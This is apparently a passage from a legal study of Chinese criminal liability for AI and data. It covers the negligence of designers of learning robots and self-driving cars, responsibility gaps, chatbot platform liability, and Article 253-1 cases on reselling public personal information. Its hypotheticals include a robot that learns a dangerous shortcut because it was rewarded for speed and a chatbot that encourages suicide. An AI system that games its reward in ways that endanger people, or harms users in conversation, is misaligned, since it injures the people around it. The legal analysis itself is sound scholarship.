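The designer has never visited the shopping centre and did not know what the robot would learn, so many scholars would acquit. They think negligence requires that a person could have foreseen the specific result, because almost any activity might hurt somebody somehow.

In *人工智能产品算法设计者的犯罪过失判断*, an article on the negligence of algorithm designers, Liu Jiazheng (2024) objects that this standard fits badly with software that works through correlations, because the standard requires designers to foresee a causal chain that the software never uses. Liu instead starts from the "sense of fear" theory (危惧感说), under which a general unease that something could go wrong may be enough for negligence.

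Wei does not require foresight of the exact chain of events, and gives the example of a Japanese hotel fire. A guest smoked in bed, and 32 people died because the hotel had no sprinklers or fire curtains. The hotel's representative had to be able to foresee deaths in case of fire, but not how the fire would start.

Zhou looks for a middle position between fairly specific foresight and mere unease. In Zhou's view, foreseeability in AI cases means foreseeing a "low-grade danger" whose details are uncertain and hard to specify.

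Under the specific standard, a court would acquit the meal robot's designer unless the dangerous shortcut itself was predictable. A standard of mere unease would cover nearly everyone who releases learning software. Wei and Zhou would probably agree that a designer who rewards a robot for speed can foresee that it may come too close to people. But Zhou's formula is vague, and a judge would struggle to tell a low-grade danger from a well-founded unease.

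Zhou can tolerate some vagueness because the theory depends mainly on whether the designer could have avoided the harm. It requires designers and manufacturers to gather information about risks and build in a systematic plan to exclude them that is reasonable given the technology of the time. For the robot, the plan might include a minimum distance from people that learning cannot override, and a test of how the robot behaves after months of simulated practice. This duty suits learned behaviour well because the designer can set limits before the sale without predicting what the robot will learn within them.

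Wei would also acquit the manufacturer if the accident would have happened anyway. In one of Wei's examples, a self-driving car kills a pedestrian whose white clothes blend into a bright sky. Wei thinks the manufacturer should have foreseen such clothing, but would acquit it if no available technology could have prevented the collision. Wei adapted the example from the Joshua Brown case. The car company improved its software soon after that accident, and Wei infers from this that it could have done so earlier.

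The inference is only partly convincing, because a quick repair suggests that the company had the technical means, but not that it could have known beforehand what needed repairing.

### When nobody can explain the decision

Lawyers call software a *black box* when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot tell why a given input led to a given output. Critics of designer liability argue that a court cannot check whether the designer took proper care if nobody can explain the robot's decision.

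Wei replies that AI is a black box to users but not to manufacturers, since experts can analyse the code and new methods of explaining AI have largely overcome the technical obstacles. This is too optimistic, because a neural network's behaviour comes from a very large number of learned numerical values, and reading the code that trained them usually reveals little about a single decision. Wei also assumes that the car simply follows a preset program, which is a rather poor description of a robot that keeps learning.

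As a fallback, Wei argues that a manufacturer that cannot explain its product has already breached a duty, since it is gambling with the lives of everyone on the road. Wei finds support for a duty to explain in ethical norms that a government expert committee issued in 2021 and in the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Neither is a strong basis for a criminal conviction over a robot, because the norms are ethical and the 2022 rules require online services to inform users how they recommend content.

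Yu Runzhi (2024) avoids much of this difficulty in *人工智能自主决策介入结果发生的因果流程的刑事归责*, an article on AI decisions that intervene between human conduct and harm. Yu argues that an autonomous decision by software, unlike the lightning in the brake example, does not break the link between conduct and result. A court needs to establish afterwards a "basic factual connection" between what a person did and the harm, but it does not need an explanation of the entire model.

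Investigators could look for such a connection by running the meal robot's software with and without a minimum distance and comparing how often the robot hits a dummy. This would show whether the designer's choice affected the risk of a collision, even if nobody could say why the robot turned left at that moment. The test wouldn't settle whether the designer was negligent, but the unexplained turn would no longer be a reason to give up on the question.

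The manufacturer's duties also continue after the sale. Huang bases a duty to act partly on the manufacturer's direct control over its products through a central server. A brake manufacturer can only warn and recall, whereas the maker of a connected robot can disable or repair every unit remotely. If the shopping centre had reported near misses in the second month and the manufacturer had done nothing, its failure to act would be easier to prove than a mistake in the original design.

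### The responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* (归责间隙) arises when an autonomous system causes harm and no person meets the conditions for liability. Chinese scholars disagree about how large the gap is under current law.

In *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任*, an article on the makers of self-driving cars, Pi Yong (2022) thinks existing offences hardly apply to the maker or user of a car while it is driving itself. A person in the driver's seat who fails to take over commits no traffic offence unless a statute specifically says so. Pi proposes a new system in which the maker is responsible for safety during production and use, and commits a crime if it refuses to perform its safety duties and the circumstances are serious.

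Pi's version closely resembles Article 286-1, the offence of refusing to perform network security duties, which Wang criticised for treating very different providers alike. That criticism applies less to Pi's version because it imposes duties on a narrower group, but its scope would still depend on how precisely the legislature defined those duties.

Wei thinks existing offences mostly suffice, and distinguishes two kinds of defect. In a *manufacturing defect*, the product departs from its design even though the maker took all possible care, for example when a sensor fails because of the limits of the material. If the maker met the relevant standards, the danger is a permitted risk. In a *design defect*, the maker carelessly ignored a reasonable alternative that would have reduced a foreseeable danger, and criminal law should apply. The meal robot seems to have a design defect if a minimum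 distance was technically feasible.

Some authors would exempt self-driving cars more broadly because they cause fewer accidents than human drivers. Wei answers that a lower accident rate does not show that nobody was negligent in a particular accident. Others fear that prosecutions would discourage innovation, and prefer damages and compulsory insurance. Wei objects that every industry could make this argument after a fatal mistake.

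Wei would acquit a manufacturer that proves it complied fully with standards, even if an inexplicable decision caused the accident. This leaves it unclear whether the manufacturer would be liable if its product met every standard but a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. It is also odd to make the manufacturer prove compliance in a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to prove guilt. Pi gives standards less weight, because in Pi's view complying with algorithm safety standards would make only the production of the car lawful.

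Manufacturers may also have few standards to comply with. Huang found in 2020 that China had no complete system of safety standards for AI products, though Wei cites a 2021 government guide that lists 72 standards for connected vehicles. The lack of a complete system weakens the manufacturer's defence and makes the intentional offence of producing goods that fail safety standards harder to apply.

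How far the law should close the gap depends on why no one is liable. If the designer, manufacturer and operator all took proper care, an acquittal is no stranger than one after an unforeseeable brake failure, and the injured woman can still seek compensation. The case for a new offence is stronger where somebody was careless but responsibility is so divided that a court can't establish who. Even then, the article on assisted driving advises restraint. Where the driver, the manufacturer and the AI provider were all negligent, it proposes using the traffic offence's gravity thresholds to narrow the two companies' liability.

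Li (2026), in *Chinese judge addresses legal questions as embodied AI industry booms*, reports that an official of the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court has outlined "layered liability" rules for harm caused by AI-powered robots.

### Generative AI: platform or author?

Chatbots and image generators do harm through content, which brings them closer to the online services that Wang studied. Panattoni (2025), in *Generative AI and criminal law*, points out that several offences begin or end with the creation of content, such as intimate images made without the subject's consent or conversations that lead to incitement to self-harm. A user who generates and spreads obscene images is an ordinary offender, but the liability of the company that runs the generator is less clear.

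Xiong Qi (2025) examines the same question for copyright in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*. Chinese rules on generative AI do not clearly separate supplying content from supplying a service. Xiong concedes that a generator differs from a host in where its content comes from and how that content is produced, but still classes its operator as a network service provider. Courts have long extended the rules for storage providers to new services by analogy, and Xiong would continue the practice. If a prompt reliably makes the model reproduce a protected work, the operator might have to change the model's parameters.

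Wang's four types fit a chatbot less well. By elimination, the company running it would be a content provider, because its own model composes the answers rather than just carrying, caching or storing other people's material. Wang's scheme has no special exemption for content providers.

Unlike newspaper editors, who can read an article before they print it, employees of a chatbot company do not normally read an answer before the user does. Treating the company as an author would therefore remove an exemption, but it would not prove a crime. For any intentional offence, a prosecutor would still have to show that somebody at the company knew what the system was producing and at least accepted it.

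Wang's technical argument against a duty to monitor would also be of little help to the company, because it concerned businesses that merely carry data. A chatbot company produces every answer on machines it controls and can filter the answer before sending it. The objections based on cost and free expression would still apply.

Xiong's classification of these companies as network service providers might give them a safe harbour in copyright cases, but if criminal courts adopted it, Article 286-1 would also apply to them, because only network service providers can commit that offence. A company could then face prosecution if it refused a regulator's order to stop its model from producing illegal images and the images spread widely. Article 287-2, aiding network crime, does not depend on the classification, but it requires the company to know that others are using its service for crime.

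Neither article covers a chatbot that encourages a lonely user to commit suicide without anybody intending it. The company has no criminal user to assist, and it may not have received a regulator's order that it could refuse. That leaves the offence of negligently causing death, which raises the same problems of foreseeability and avoidability as the meal robot case. The user's own decision is a further obstacle to attributing the death to anyone else.

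*Criminal Risks and Prospective Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence* concludes that existing criminal law lacks targeted measures, though it also gives first priority to developing the technology. *大模型刑事风险的数据犯罪规制模式*, an article on large models, also finds it uncertain which offences apply. It proposes relying on data crime law instead, with a new offence of illegal data processing. That offence might help when a company trains a model on stolen records, but it would not cover the suicide case if the company had obtained and handled all its data lawfully.

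## Criminal protection of data and control of algorithms

Chinese criminal law has no general offence of misusing data. Prosecutors mostly choose between two provisions, and the same act can fall under both.

The second paragraph of Article 285 of the criminal code makes it a crime to obtain data from a computer system, in breach of state rules, by breaking into the system or using other technical means, if the circumstances are serious. The content of the data does not matter. Prosecutors read "breaking into" broadly, and in one national guiding case it covered an outsider who logged in with an employee's password.

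**Article 253-1**, the offence of infringing citizens' personal information (侵犯公民个人信息罪), depends on the content of the information. Shi Juhang (2018) explains in *侵犯公民个人信息罪“情节严重”的法理重述* that it punishes people who sell or provide personal information in breach of state rules, if the circumstances are serious. It also punishes people who steal personal information or obtain it illegally by other means. Those who sell information they received through their work get heavier sentences.

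Copying a hospital's patient records by hacking falls under both provisions. It is harder to say what crime someone commits by copying details that anyone can look up. Wang published a comparative article on the criminal protection of data, *数据刑法保护的比较考察与体系建构*, in 2021. Wang examined the copying of publicly available details under Article 253-1 in the 2022 article on public personal information.

### Two sellers of company records

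In March 2018 a seller surnamed Li bought a membership of Qichacha, a commercial site that republishes company records. Li downloaded records in bulk, sorted them into lists of company representatives' names and contact details, and sold the lists on the shopping site Taobao. Courts in Jiangsu convicted Li under Article 253-1, along with 20 buyers who mainly wanted the lists for marketing. In 2020 a seller surnamed Wu did much the same, selling more than 18,000 entries for a profit of just over 10,000 yuan. Prosecutors intervened, and the police dropped the case. Wang starts from this contrast. He found more than 40 similar cases by searching published judgments for the names of such sites.

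Wu's profit could have counted against Wu, because a 2017 judicial interpretation uses illegal gains as one measure of "serious circumstances". Shi objects that the size of the gain is not necessarily connected to the harm to the people on the list.

Courts that convict usually require a *second authorisation* (二次授权). They accept that anyone may collect public information, but require fresh consent from each person before the collector passes it on. They rely on a clause in the 2017 interpretation that treats transferring lawfully collected information without consent as "providing" it. Wang answers that this clause only explains the word "provide" and does not deal with public information. Wang also sees no reason why reselling the information should infringe a right that collecting it does not. And a site like Qichacha could hardly operate if it had to contact a huge number of people one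 by one for consent.

Zhou Guangquan asks instead whether the use clearly conflicts with the purpose for which the person disclosed the information. Two drafts of the Personal Information Protection Law contained a stricter version of this test. Wang finds the approach more coherent because it treats collection and resale alike, but too uncertain for criminal law. People who post on social media often don't know what their purpose is. A crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, can read a site's technical instructions but cannot determine why someone posted something.

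The legislature dropped the purpose rule from the final law. Article 27 now permits people to process public information within a reasonable scope unless the person concerned has expressly refused, and requires consent if the processing has a major effect on that person's rights. Article 1036 of the Civil Code is similar.

### Wang's test of openness

German data protection law punishes the misuse of personal data only if the data are not "generally accessible". In the late 1990s two German courts held that vehicle owners' details were public, since anyone could get them by showing a legitimate interest. The Federal Court of Justice later rejected this view, because the registry has to examine that interest before it releases anything. On the prevailing view, the land register is therefore not generally accessible, but the commercial register is. Wang traces the rule to the German constitution,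 which protects everyone's right to inform themselves from generally accessible sources.

The Chinese offence has no such restriction in its wording, so Wang has to derive one from the legal interest it protects. Wang identifies this interest as a person's right to control their own information, which is wider than privacy, so public information can still deserve protection. But people who publish their details without conditions have given general consent, and where a statute requires publication, the public interest replaces consent. Wang concludes that liability should depend on how open the information actually is (客观开放程度).

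Suppose a woman runs a small printing firm. The firm has to file an annual report with its phone number and email address, and a national website publishes them. Someone uses a crawler to copy her details and those of 50,000 other business owners, then sells the list to paper suppliers.

Her details are fully open even if visitors have to register or solve a captcha, because anyone can do that. Wang would acquit the operator of both collecting and selling them, and would acquit the suppliers too. The profit makes no difference, and marketing calls still count as "reasonable" use in criminal law. The suppliers could have found the same numbers themselves, only more slowly.

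The exemption ends if the printer tells the operator to stop and it keeps selling her number, because she has expressly refused. It also ends if the processing harms her major interests, by which Wang means interests such as life, physical safety, freedom and property. A person who gathers the details to defraud her can be guilty of both fraud and the Article 253-1 offence. If nobody can establish what the buyers did with the list, Wang gives the seller the benefit of the doubt.

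Property records are only partly open. Under the 2019 rules, owners and interested parties can consult the property register, but they must apply and state their purpose. Obtaining an entry outside that procedure may be a crime, and so may copying social media posts that only a person's friends can see. Wang therefore supports the conviction of a website owner surnamed Ke, who paid estate agents to upload homeowners' names and phone numbers and then sold them to other members. The homeowners had authorised the agents to make only limited use of these details.

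Finally, a hacker might leak her customer account on a forum. Anyone could then download it, but Wang would still punish a downloader who knows the leak was illegal, if the circumstances are serious. The customer keeps her rights to have the data corrected or deleted, however many people have seen it.

### How well the test holds up

Wang's test is easier to apply than the alternatives because a programmer can check for a login page or an access condition before starting the crawler, but cannot ask 50,000 business owners about their purposes.

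It is less convincing on the harm from selling data in bulk. Wang reasons that the seller merely saves buyers time, but the time it takes to gather data often protects people. A fraudster who has to look up every number by hand will reach far fewer victims than one who buys a list. Wang recognises elsewhere in the article that modern processing can threaten people's freedom even when the data are public, and gives this as a reason for going beyond privacy. The openness test applies to each detail separately, so it does little to address that concern unless an exception applies.

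Wang explains the exception for refusal as the withdrawal of a presumed consent, which also fits only voluntary disclosure. The printer never consented to the publication of her company's details, because the law required it. Under the more careful rule in Ning Yuan's *“个人信息已公开”作为合法处理事由的法理基础和规则适用* (2022), a refusal normally blocks further processing, but not where it would defeat the purpose of a compulsory disclosure. The printer could then probably stop the sale of a marketing list, but she could not stop a supplier from checking who represents her firm.

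Ning also keeps a version of the purpose test, under which the processing must objectively match the purpose of the disclosure but may be done for profit. This avoids some of Wang's criticism, since a court can find the purpose of a company register in the statute and need not determine anyone's intentions. But Ning is interpreting the Personal Information Protection Law, and Wang accepts that a purpose test may be workable in civil law. The printer might therefore win a lawsuit against the list seller even if a criminal court acquits the seller.

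Wang's appeal to the unity of the legal order works better here than it did for safe harbour, because the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law contain nearly the same exemption, so a prosecutor cannot easily invoke one against the other. The word "reasonable" is still open to interpretation, and if civil courts came to read it as Ning does, the exemption alone would no longer clear the list seller. Wang would then also need the premise that the exemption may be read more generously in criminal law than in civil law. Wang defends this premise by arguing that criminal law should be restrained and that prosecutions could damage the data market.

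Other papers reach similar results with different reasoning. *个人信息保护法与侵犯公民个人信息罪的衔接机制* (2024) treats the reasonable handling of public information as a new, independent justification. This places the question at the second stage of the three-stage scheme, whereas Wang would usually find no violation of the legal interest in the first place. *Criminal law doctrinal analysis of "Doxing" disclosed personal information* applies the statutory exceptions to doxing, which means exposing someone online by gathering their details. Doxing with public information is generally not the crime of infringing citizens' personal information, but the person's express refusal and a significant impact on them can make it one.

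Wang also thinks the state should publish less. China Judgments Online, the official database of court decisions, published more than 35 million criminal and civil documents between 2014 and 2019, and about 17% of them contained unmasked personal information. Wang doubts that the public needs each party's birth date, sex and home district to judge whether a court was fair. It makes sense to test purpose before release, while the decision rests with one authority and not with the thousands of strangers who may later use the information.

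### What data offences should protect

The operator of the crawler might still face charges under Article 285 after an acquittal under Article 253-1. If the program had to defeat a captcha, a prosecutor could call this "other technical means" and base the charge on it, even though the same captcha would count as a trivial formality under Article 253-1. Wang's test is an interpretation of Article 253-1 and does not settle this.

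The answer depends on which legal interest Article 285 protects. Yang Zhiqiong argues that Chinese courts misjudge data offences because the older computer crimes, built around machines and networks, have obscured them. Yang wants data security to be an independent legal interest with three components that engineers already use: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Copying a secret customer file violates its confidentiality, falsifying a pollution sensor's readings violates their integrity, and locking a company out of its own records violates their availability. Judges can use these components to distinguish an attack on data from an attack on a computer.

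*数据犯罪的双重法益及其保护路径* (2024) objects that if data security is the only protected interest, courts will wrongly convict people for using public data. The objection holds if security means respect for any technical barrier. It is weaker against Yang's three components, because copying a phone number from a public register reveals no secret, changes nothing and locks nobody out. The article proposes a double interest, with data security as the shell and the right to decide about one's data as the core. If a court required a violation of both, the crawler's operator would probably be acquitted, as under Wang's test.

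*数据刑法保护路径的分歧与解决方案* (2024) goes further and proposes changing the statute. It distinguishes formal protection, which the computer crimes give to data of any content, from substantive protection, which covers the interest behind the content. It finds that courts choose different offences because the code never connects the two. It would abolish stand-alone formal protection and add dedicated provisions on data security. This would be an improvement for the printer's phone number, because a court would look mainly at her interest in it and less at the captcha. The effect on other data depends on the new provisions, which could easily reintroduce formal protection under another name.

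These theories hardly address the company whose website the crawler copied. *数字经济时代数据要素的法益识别与刑法保护* (2025) argues that data are now mainly a raw material for cloud computing and AI, and that their holders' property and market interests need protection. It would punish some takings of data as theft. But it concedes that theft normally deprives the owner of the thing, which copying does not, so it prefers a special law. Fang, in *The Limitation of Criminal Law Protection of Enterprise Data Rights and Interests*, would in principle not punish the taking of company data when no technical intrusion was involved. That seems the better default, because a company that loses business to a copier can sue for unfair competition.

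In *数字化背景下公共数据的刑法保护*, Su Yongsheng (2025) proposes new offences for public data, including destroying it and using it illegally. The basic offence would require intent and actual harm to the data, and would carry at most a year in prison. Copying the company register without disturbing it would probably not qualify.

### Algorithms

No known text by Wang is devoted to algorithms. The 2022 article touches on them in one example, in which a person who uses public information to build profiles and discriminate by race or sex harms major interests and loses the exemption. Even then, as *Criminalisation of the illegal use of personal data* points out, the offence in Article 253-1 covers illegally obtaining and providing information but not illegally using it. An employer who scraped applicants' profiles in order to reject women could be guilty, while a bank that ran a discriminatory model on lawfully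 collected customer records would not be.

Yu Chong would intervene earlier, through *criminal compliance* (刑事合规), a company's internal system for preventing offences, which criminal law considers when assessing the company. Developers would have to make their algorithms explainable and the data behind decisions transparent, so that courts could trace "algorithmic bullying" (算法霸凌) to the fault of particular people. This would help with proof, but China has no general offence of discriminatory treatment to charge them with. The state has regulated recommendation algorithms mainly through administrative rules, which since March 2022 have required services to offer a convenient way to switch recommendations off, according to an article translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Cheng Yiqiao (2026), in *论信息网络安全管理义务的刑法评价及类型化展开*, would apply Article 286-1 to some of these algorithms, when a platform's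 own design creates a risk or markedly amplifies it. A site whose software pushes an illegal video to a million viewers would then have a duty that a site merely storing the video would not, although Wang classifies both as hosts.
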